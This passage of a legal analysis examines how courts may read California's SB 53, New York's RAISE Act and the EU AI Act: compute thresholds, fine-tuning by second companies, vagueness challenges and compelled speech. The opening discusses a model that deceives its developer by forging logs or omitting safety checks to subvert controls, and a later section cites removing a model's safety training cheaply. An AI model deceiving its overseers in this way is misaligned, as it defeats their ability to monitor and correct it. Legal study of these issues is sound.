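On its wording, the exception doesn't apply, although the developer would say that everything happened during a test. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and the test's designers wanted to elicit hacking. That result also makes sense. Developers who test for deception expect to find some, and a duty to report every instance might discourage them from testing for it. The government learns more from deception that appears when nobody was looking for it. If the imitation bank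 was completely sealed off, the developer should argue that the episode did not demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by writing in every test plan that the test could also reveal deception. A judge would probably look at the test itself and ask whether its designers had given the model a reason and an opportunity to deceive. Courts are used to such inquiries into human purpose.

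### How courts are likely to decide

Courts applying either law will very probably count a goal as an "objective" if the developer encoded it or an expert can deduce it from the system's behaviour. A stricter test would leave the word "implicit" with no effect. A new statutory definition could change this, but few companies have a reason to fight over the phrase because it excludes so little.

The meaning of "deceptive" is less predictable. A California judge will probably not require proof of human-like intention, because the provision imposes a duty to report and judges must construe SB 53 liberally under section 5(b). The judge must still give the words "to subvert" some meaning, so a single false sentence is unlikely to be enough. The judge will more likely ask whether the model misled its developer in a way that worked to weaken a control, and infer the answer from repeated runs, logs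 and the circumstances. Under that test, the forged log qualifies, but the missing safety check qualifies only if the omissions follow a pattern.

Developers will reply that a provision carrying penalties of up to $1 million should be read narrowly. That argument would be stronger if engineers found a reliable way to detect a plan to mislead inside a model, because an intent test would then be practical. Reporting practice could also influence courts. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If these show that developers report deception only when a model's reasoning reveals a plan, and the office accepts this for several years, a judge may hesitate to require them to report other cases.

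The courts' reading of the evaluation exception is easier to predict. Courts will probably limit the exception to tests designed to provoke deception, unless the drafting history shows that the legislature meant to exempt all testing.

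## Which models will count as frontier models?

When a model forges its developer's logs, SB 53 requires a report only if the model is a "frontier model", which depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. Courts can easily apply this threshold to models far above or below it. For models near the threshold, lawyers can argue about whose computing counts, which operations count and what the "model" is.

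### The thresholds at the end of 2026

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | General-purpose models. The Commission's indicator is more than 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or pictures or video from text |
| Stricter tier | Developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The same | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
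| Can a developer rebut the number? | No | No | Yes |
| Can an authority add a model below it? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act identified large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word, so lawyers in each state will cite the other's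 rulings. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU also amended its Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note. The changes described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but do not change the compute thresholds.

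California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for compulsory independent testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The recommendations are not law, but if the legislature adopted the baseline standards, the 10^26 threshold would matter less, because some duties would apply on both sides of it.

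### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute used to train a large language model as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token (a fragment of text), the computer performs about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind courts, give this formula for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so engineers count only these "active" parameters when applying the formula.

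Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 5×10^11 active parameters on 3×10^13 tokens:

6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations

That is 10% below California's threshold and nine times the EU's. If the model had 2×10^12 total parameters, an expert who used that total in the formula would get 3.6×10^26 and wrongly conclude that Alder was far over California's threshold.

Alder then uses another 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26. Section 22757.11(i)(2) of SB 53 adds the computing power for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original run, so Alder now has a frontier model. The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning counts even if a single round is small. If Alder had instead released the model and retrained it every month with 10^24 operations, the eleventh update would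 have made it a frontier model.

### When a second company does the added training

Now suppose that Alder stops training at 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a different company, Birch, does the reinforcement learning. The resulting model is the same. But SB 53 imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", and it isn't clear that either company is one.

Section 22757.11(h), in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training a frontier model. The definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). Birch has used only 2×10^25 operations. Alder used more, but its own model never crossed the compute threshold. On this reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to report what the frontier model does.

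The state would answer that the specifications in subdivision (i) include the counting rule in (i)(2), which adds the original run to whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The rule doesn't expressly require the same developer to have made the preceding model. On that reading, Birch's figure would be 1.1×10^26.

Each side can argue that the other's reading leaves words without effect. Birch will say that if the original run always counts, anyone who trains a frontier model will always have used enough computing power, so the phrase about what "the person has used" adds nothing. The state can reply that the phrase, together with "intends to use", covers developers who are partway through a training run. If the state argues that Birch's reading leaves (i)(2) without effect, Birch can reply that the rule still applies when a company builds on its own earlier model.

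Birch has the stronger argument on ordinary meaning, because few people would say that it "used" the computers Alder ran a year earlier. The act's purpose also supports Birch's position. In its findings, the legislature mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and an analysis prepared for the California Legislature includes a statement that the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations and are spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The state's best arguments are that section 5(b) calls for the act to be construed liberally and that it would be awkward for a frontier model to have no responsible developer.

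The drafting history is ambiguous. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to SB 53, separately covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, either because the legislature wanted to leave these companies out or because it thought (i)(2) was enough. SB 1047 would not have applied to Birch either, because Birch used too little compute and Alder's model was not a covered model.

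A California court will probably hold that Birch is not a frontier developer, though this is one of the less certain forecasts. The result could change if Alder and Birch belonged to the same group. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't mention combining their compute, so a group might try to stay under the compute threshold by splitting one training run between two subsidiaries. A judge would probably disregard a split arranged for that purpose. New York's act makes it easier to do so because it defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

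### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. Birch used 22% of Alder's training compute, which is below the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, so it is not a provider.

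If Alder keeps its figures secret, Birch could become the provider of a model with systemic risk. When a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Birch used well over that amount, so it has good reason to look for published parameter and token counts that would let it estimate Alder's compute.

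| Who does the training | Frontier developer under SB 53? | Provider with systemic-risk duties under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does all of it, 1.1×10^26 | Alder | Alder |
| Alder 9×10^25, Birch 2×10^25 | Probably neither | Alder, and Birch too if it can't know or estimate Alder's figure |
| Alder 9×10^25, Birch 4×10^25 | Probably neither | Both |
| Alder 9×10^25, Birch 1.1×10^26 | Birch | Both |

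The table assumes that both companies offer their models in the EU. Alder therefore has EU duties in every row, without the gap that California leaves.

But the Commission treats one-third only as an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and changing the risk can cost very little. Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's language models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). The CJEU could hold that someone who did this to a much more capable model had become its provider. The Commission would find it harder to impose a fine on that basis, because *Dansk Rørindustri* limits its freedom to depart from its own published rules.

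### Which operations count

The Commission tells providers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but not compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. SB 53 has no comparable list, and whether any of these three uses counts could decide a case about a model near the compute threshold.

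**Synthetic data.** Suppose Alder had an older model with 5×10^11 active parameters generate 1.5×10^13 tokens of training text, and added the best tenth to its training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this took 1.5×10^25 operations. The Commission would count all of them, including those spent on the discarded nine-tenths, unless Alder had made the data public. Counting them would bring Alder's total before any reinforcement learning to 1.05×10^26. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. SB 53 mentions only the original run and later changes, so Alder could argue that generating training text comes before a training run and is not part of it. A judge would very probably count the operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, because the model learns directly from those answers.

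Computers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again when needed. If Alder's computers recalculated everything, they would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total would rise from 9×10^25 operations to 1.2×10^26. The Commission doesn't count these repeated operations. SB 53 refers to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, which literally includes them, but a judge might hesitate to make a company's duties depend on how much memory its chips had.

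In distillation, engineers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Training a distilled model with 10^11 parameters on 2×10^13 tokens takes only 1.2×10^25 operations, although the model may be almost as capable as its teacher. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute the teacher used to generate unpublished training data. An earlier version of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted some distilled models as frontier models regardless of how much compute their own training used. The 2026 text doesn't, and a New York judge would probably infer that the legislature meant to leave them out. California's definition never mentioned them. If developers instead shrink a model by deleting some of its weights and retraining the rest, that looks like a modification of "a preceding foundation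 model", so the compute from the original training run would count.

### "Broad data set" and "generality of output"

Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model unless it is also a foundation model. Adams and colleagues note that researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) used it for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. SB 53 requires both of these features and also requires that the model be "designed for generality of output".

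"Broad" could mean large or varied. Trillions of letters of DNA are a large data set but not a varied one. The other two conditions suggest that "broad" means varied, because size alone doesn't make a data set produce a general model. On that reading, a weather model would fall outside SB 53 at any size. A biology model trained on DNA, proteins and millions of scientific papers would be much harder to classify.

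The word "designed" in SB 53 gives developers an argument in California that they wouldn't have in Europe. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can competently do. In the Commission's examples, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. SB 53's definition also depends on what the designers intended, so a company could argue that it designed its model only for programming. Judges are unlikely to accept this if the model also drafts contracts and answers medical questions, or if the company advertises it for general office work. Most coding models also begin as general language models, and further training on code doesn't make the original training data any narrower.

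### Internal use and early access

A model can be a frontier model under SB 53 even if its developer never deploys it, because the law classifies models by their training. It is harder to tell whether early access counts as deployment, since SB 53 excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. If a developer gives a model to 500 paying businesses and calls the arrangement a test, a judge will probably ask what the businesses did with it. If they ran their customer service on it, that suggests the access wasn't mainly for evaluation, even if they also sent feedback.

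The first RAISE bill defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use. New York's final text adopts California's narrower definition, but it also forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A company whose New York staff use an unreleased model would probably have to file. If the model runs on servers in Texas, the company could argue that it operates the model there, but the act covers operation "in whole or in part" in New York.

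In the EU, a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it for distribution or use. The Commission's examples include a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU, even though the definition seems to require giving the model to someone else. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

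Recital 97 supports the Commission's reading, since it exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, but a recital can't override an article. The CJEU will probably accept the reading where an unreleased model is used to provide a service to European customers, such as checking their insurance claims. It is less likely to accept it where the model only helps engineers design its successor, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

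### "Substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and must then follow that explanation.

A court would probably start from the test in the developer's framework, because the legislature invited companies to write one, but it might not treat that test as decisive. Suppose the framework counts an update as substantial only if it uses at least 10% of the original compute, and an update using 0.1% teaches the model to operate a computer by itself. The developer has followed its framework, but almost everyone would call the change substantial. A judge could find that the framework describes how the company applies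 the statute and can't narrow the statute itself. The developer could fairly reply that it had published its test in advance and nobody objected.

The Commission avoids this problem for original providers by treating a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all the provider's later changes. The provider must therefore keep its documents and risk assessments up to date whether or not a change is substantial.

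### Where the model ends

A company that adds instructions, a search tool and a filter to somebody else's model has built a system without using any training compute. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and under that definition the company has not modified the model either. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train and attach to an existing model, would seem to be part of the model because it consists of trained parameters.

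Companies have used this boundary in disputes before. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which trained a facial-recognition system on up to three billion pictures, told regulators that its algorithm was separate from its database of numerical descriptions of faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. They attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, so the technical argument probably had little effect on the outcome.

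Where a court draws the boundary of a model could matter more under a compute threshold. Suppose a product contains two language models, each trained separately with 6×10^25 operations, and a program that sends each question to whichever model suits it better. Only their combined compute exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53. The state could argue that the whole product is one model, because SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "system". A judge would probably disagree, because the threshold applies to the compute used to train "a foundation model", and the product contains two. If the developer had trained the two parts together, so that neither worked properly alone, the state would have the stronger case.

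### Proving compute in court

The developer holds nearly all the evidence. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, so the Attorney General would have to demand the records or rely on outside estimates. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects an estimate to two significant figures and a description of the estimation method.

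An expert who doesn't know how many tokens a developer used can start from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose invoices show that a developer used 50,000 chips for 52 days, each with a maximum speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second:

- at 40% of maximum speed, the total is 8.9×10^25;
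- at 50%, it is 1.1×10^26.

Invoices don't show that percentage. Monitoring software may report that the chips were 95% "utilised", but this often means that they were busy 95% of the time, not that they ran at 95% of their maximum speed. A lawyer who confused the two would more than double the estimate. The maximum speed also depends on how many digits of precision the chips used. Both the Commission and SB 53 count low-precision operations the same as any others.

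The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A reported 9×10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 6.3×10^25 to 1.17×10^26, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 has no margin of error, and the state would have to show that the true figure was more likely than not above the threshold. The state's best evidence might be what the developer told the Commission, or the developer's pre-training plan. The plan is relevant because SB 53 also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power. If a developer kept the detailed logs but offered the court only a rough estimate, California's Evidence Code would let a judge or jury view the estimate with distrust.

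### A capable model below the line

Developers can make a model more capable without adding training compute, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations might then match one trained with ten times as much, but SB 53's requirements would still not apply to it. The legislature wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. A judge would very likely follow the Supreme Court's approach in *Duguid* and leave it to the legislature to extend the law.

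California also decided against letting an official change the definition of a frontier model. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules about the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices California faces as it implements the law. Under the current text, only the legislature can make that choice. New York's regulator may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, but a rule that replaced 10^26 with a lower number would contradict the statute.

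The AI Act is more flexible in both directions. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model that has an equivalent impact, and it can change the compute threshold by delegated act. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can try to prove that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission says that this standard rises as models improve, so the provider of a 2024 model has a better argument every year. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The provider has to comply while it waits for a decision.

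### In, out and contestable

| Model | SB 53 | Systemic-risk rules of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General language model, 5×10^26, sold worldwide | In | In |
| The same model, used only by its developer's researchers | In, but no transparency report yet | Contestable, probably out |
| General language model, estimated at 9×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 | Contestable | In |
| Another company's 9×10^25 model with 2×10^25 of added training | Contestable, probably no frontier developer | In; the original provider has the duties |
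| Biology model trained on DNA and scientific papers, 2×10^26 | Contestable | Contestable |
| Weather model, 2×10^26 | Out | Out |
| Distilled model with near-frontier abilities, 8×10^24 | Out | Contestable; the Commission could designate it |

Courts are very likely to accept the clear entries, because they would have to ignore the 10^26 threshold or the definition of a foundation model to decide otherwise. These entries cover the largest companies' strongest general models, which most people would call frontier models anyway. The contestable entries depend on facts that only developers know, and a company with a model just below 10^26 can use the counting method that suits it until somebody challenges it.

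An official counting method would do more than any single ruling to settle these cases. A California court might borrow the Commission's method, which was published two months before SB 53 became law, but it wouldn't have to. The Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it has to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. If the department recommended that the law specify whose compute counts, and the legislature agreed, Birch would know whether it had to report anything.

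## Can companies have these definitions struck down or narrowed?

A company that can't tell whether a statute covers it can ask the court for a favourable reading, or argue that the wording is too unclear for the state to enforce, an objection American lawyers call vagueness. Federal courts in California ruled on two such challenges in March 2026. xAI failed to block a law on AI training data, while NetChoice, an association of internet companies, kept parts of a children's privacy law blocked. xAI also argued that the training-data law forces it to speak, and that argument could defeat SB 53's publication duties even if their wording is clear.

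### The test for vagueness

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires laws to give fair notice. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people of ordinary intelligence can't reasonably work out what it forbids, or if it is so imprecise that it encourages officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Doubts about a few borderline cases are not enough to strike it down. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that judges should tolerate more uncertainty in economic regulation, because businesses can study a law before they act and ask officials what it means. Judges also tolerate more uncertainty when the penalties are civil, and less when a law restricts speech.

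A company can bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the law is unclear about what that company does. It can also bring a facial challenge, asking the judge to block the law for everyone. Facial challenges are harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company bringing one on free-speech grounds must establish the law's full scope, then show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

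A company that is plainly covered by a law normally can't challenge it as vague by arguing that its application to others is unclear. A developer that trained a model with 5×10^26 operations would struggle to challenge the definition of "frontier model" by pointing to models trained with close to 10^26 operations. Birch, the imaginary company that added some training to Alder's model, could challenge the definition based on its own situation.

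### "Dataset": *X.AI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the datasets and how many data points they contain. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, arguing that the statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that developers can't know what else to include because the list of topics isn't exhaustive.

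Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog post in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his decision at length. He counted it against xAI that the company used "dataset" "with ease" throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the word was ambiguous by industry standards. He also thought that the 12 topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and that a list doesn't have to be complete.

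Bernal's answer works less well for "data point". A 750-word web page could be one data point or, if the developer counts tokens, about a thousand. The statute allows developers to give ranges, but that doesn't help a developer that doesn't know which unit to count.

The judge left two of xAI's questions open. The first was whether data used in "development" differs from data used in "training". He said the answer would need evidence about the legislature's intent and the industry's usage. The second was whether developers must report on systems they license from others. He declined to answer that because xAI had challenged the law only as applied to itself and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

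Accounts of the order differ on how firm it was. The blog's headline suggests that the law is probably constitutional, whereas MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) highlights Bernal's statement that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. He was referring only to the free-speech claim, and in the next sentence he found that a possibility was not a likelihood. On vagueness, he found the record too thin and said that later evidence might change the result. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's analysis, is therefore right that he did not endorse the law's constitutionality. He held that xAI had not yet proved its case, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

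xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Bernal has paused the proceedings before him, and the law remains in force.

### "Materially detrimental": *NetChoice v. Bonta*

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 applies to online services that children are likely to use. It forbids businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Some other uses of data are lawful only if the business has a compelling reason to think they are in the "best interests of children". The act also bans manipulative designs ("dark patterns") that lead children to give up privacy or do something harmful.

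In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) kept all these restrictions blocked on 12 March because they were probably too vague. The state had argued that "material detriment" means meaningful harm, and gave examples such as using a child's data to recommend gambling. Smith replied that these were extreme cases and that the statute gave no guidance on sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. A business with millions of young users could be liable if any one of them suffered a harm that an official considered material.

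The state borrowed its reading of "best interests" from family law, where judges have used the phrase for decades. But a family judge examines the circumstances of one child, while an online business has to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. Requiring a business to have "reason to know" of the harm didn't solve this problem, because it is unclear what counts as harm. The act defines "dark pattern", but the definition doesn't specify which harms count either.

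NetChoice lost the rest of its case. It had argued that the act's coverage and its rule on estimating users' ages violated free speech, but the judges held that it had not shown how those provisions work across all the businesses they affect, including ride-hailing and ticketing services.

### Why some words survived

| Words | What a company has to work out | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| "dataset" | Which collections of data it used | xAI did not show that the word is vague |
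| "high-level summary" | How to describe those data under 12 headings | The same |
| "reasonable level of certainty" about users' ages | How sure it must be, given the risks of its own data practices | The trial judge in *NetChoice* rejected the vagueness challenge |
| "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being | Whether any child might suffer a harm that matters | Blocked |
| "best interests of children" | What is good for every child who might use the service | Blocked |

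A company can apply the terms that survived mainly by looking at its own data and practices, but to apply the terms that failed, it must predict how strangers will react and then judge which reactions are serious. Having a definition made little difference, since "dataset" survived without one and "dark pattern" failed despite having one. Vague adjectives don't explain the results either, because "reasonable" is as vague as "material".

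This explanation rests on two preliminary rulings. They also differ in procedure, which matters because Bernal wanted evidence about xAI's particular situation, while NetChoice could show the uncertainty from the statute's text alone.

### "Materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight"

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale the act specifies. A developer challenging this definition will quote *NetChoice* on the word "materially". But SB 53 applies the word to harm that can be counted in deaths, serious injuries and dollars, unlike the California children's law in that case, which applied it to "well-being".

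The remaining uncertainty is about causation. Suppose a chemist makes a nerve agent in ten steps, and a model provided an explanation of one step that was also available in any university library. Judges regularly answer questions like this. Under California injury law, the test is whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, and in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its legal immunity for users' content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal.

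The developer's better argument is that SB 53, like the children's law, requires predictions, because a developer must assess catastrophic risks before anyone has been hurt. However, the act mostly requires a large developer to follow its own published assessment method, not to predict correctly, and it excuses false statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

"Meaningful human oversight" is probably less vulnerable than *NetChoice* makes it look. The state in that case offered "meaningful harm" as a clearer version of "material detriment", and Smith found that it clarified nothing. Oversight, however, is something a developer does, and the developer's own records show who was watching a model and what they could have changed. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as vague, but said it did not doubt the constitutionality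 of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A developer that promises human oversight in its published safety framework would also face the answer Bernal gave xAI, that the company uses the phrase easily enough itself.

An agency can reduce the uncertainty by writing rules, as Colorado's Attorney General is doing under a new law on automated decisions. The law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several draft rules go beyond the statute, and asks the state to narrow its presumption about material influence. Such rules can answer a complaint of vagueness, but they also give companies a new argument that the agency exceeded its powers. Crenshaw also complains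 that the state has only promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Such a promise would not save a vague statute, because the next Attorney General can abandon it.

A facial vagueness challenge to either phrase will probably fail, because SB 53 carries only civil penalties, applies to sophisticated companies and clearly covers a core set of cases. However, no agency can issue binding rules on what SB 53's definitions mean, which weakens one of the reasons *Hoffman Estates* gave for leniency towards economic regulation. The forecast would change if the legislature added criminal penalties, or if the state tried to punish a developer merely for misjudging a risk.

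### Narrowing a term to save the statute

A judge who finds a phrase too broad can narrow it instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, argued that a federal law against depriving people of "honest services" was vague. The Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks, then held that Skilling had not committed that offence because he had taken neither. A company may therefore gain as much from a narrow reading as from having the law struck down.

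Federal judges have less freedom to narrow a state statute than a federal one. They may do so only if the text readily allows it, and California's courts can later reject their reading. The Ninth Circuit can also ask the California Supreme Court what a phrase means.

SB 53 would be easier to uphold than the children's law. A judge could read "materially contribute" as the substantial-factor test, and "meaningful" oversight as a real ability to change what the model does. The text allows both readings, and the Attorney General's lawyers might propose them to save the statute. If the court agreed, developers would have a clearer and possibly easier standard to meet.

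### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also protects companies from having to speak. How well a disclosure law survives depends on which test a judge applies:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Who favours it in *X.AI v. Bonta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI, on appeal |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
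| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products or services | The disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome | Supporters of the law |

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A doctor, for instance, might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. Bernal left open whether the state could show that high-level summaries are useful to consumers. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, which supports California, Harrow and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summaries to a list of ingredients. They argue that the usual definition of commercial speech, speech that does no more than propose a transaction, comes from cases about voluntary advertising and doesn't fit compulsory disclosures well. The Knight Institute's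 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law on free-speech grounds, arguing that citizens can't make informed decisions about AI systems while the companies control all the information.

xAI's reply is that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. It can also cite the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision blocking a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. As Lawfare explains, the appeal judges treated those reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a fair question about a statute whose list of topics is open-ended.

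According to LawAI, a research institute, xAI's arguments would also call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. Parts of SB 53 are easy to defend, such as the duty to state a model's release date and intended uses. The required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to defend because they contain judgments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a provision of the children's law that required businesses to give their opinion on whether their services might harm children, even though those reports were confidential. The state can answer that engineers can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, and that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own method.

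If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013, the factual parts of SB 53 are probably safe, and the risk assessments somewhat less so. If it applies strict scrutiny, both are in danger of being struck down. Judges might then block the duty to publish without deciding what "catastrophic risk" means.

### Lawsuits that may never reach the definitions

xAI's suit against Colorado's original AI law, filed in April 2026, included a vagueness claim. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its own claim was that the law violates equal protection, which doesn't require a judge to interpret any technical term.

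The parties agreed to suspend enforcement, and Colorado repealed the law in May before it took effect. A narrower replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described the suit as pending. xAI would now have to object to different words, such as "materially influence", and any ruling on those would help lawyers arguing about "materially contribute".

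Delay in suing can also keep a judge from reaching the merits. In July xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on software that generates fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

Federal action may make these challenges unnecessary. An executive order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and a legislative framework followed in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. An executive order can't displace a state statute without an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. Mills reported in October that there was still no federal AI law. If Congress overrode SB 53, California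 judges would have little reason to interpret its definitions unless the federal act copied them.

### Legal certainty in the EU

EU law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. The Court of Justice tolerates some lack of clarity in rules for businesses. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs a lawyer to understand it.

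In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence" but did not define the term. The CJEU upheld the directive and interpreted the term to mean a patent breach of a duty of care, noting that the concept was already familiar in the member states' legal systems. "Infers" is not an established legal concept, so a lender challenging Article 3(1) of the AI Act would have a somewhat better argument than the shipping organisations did. The Court would still probably interpret the word rather than annul the provision, because Recital 12 helps explain what it means.

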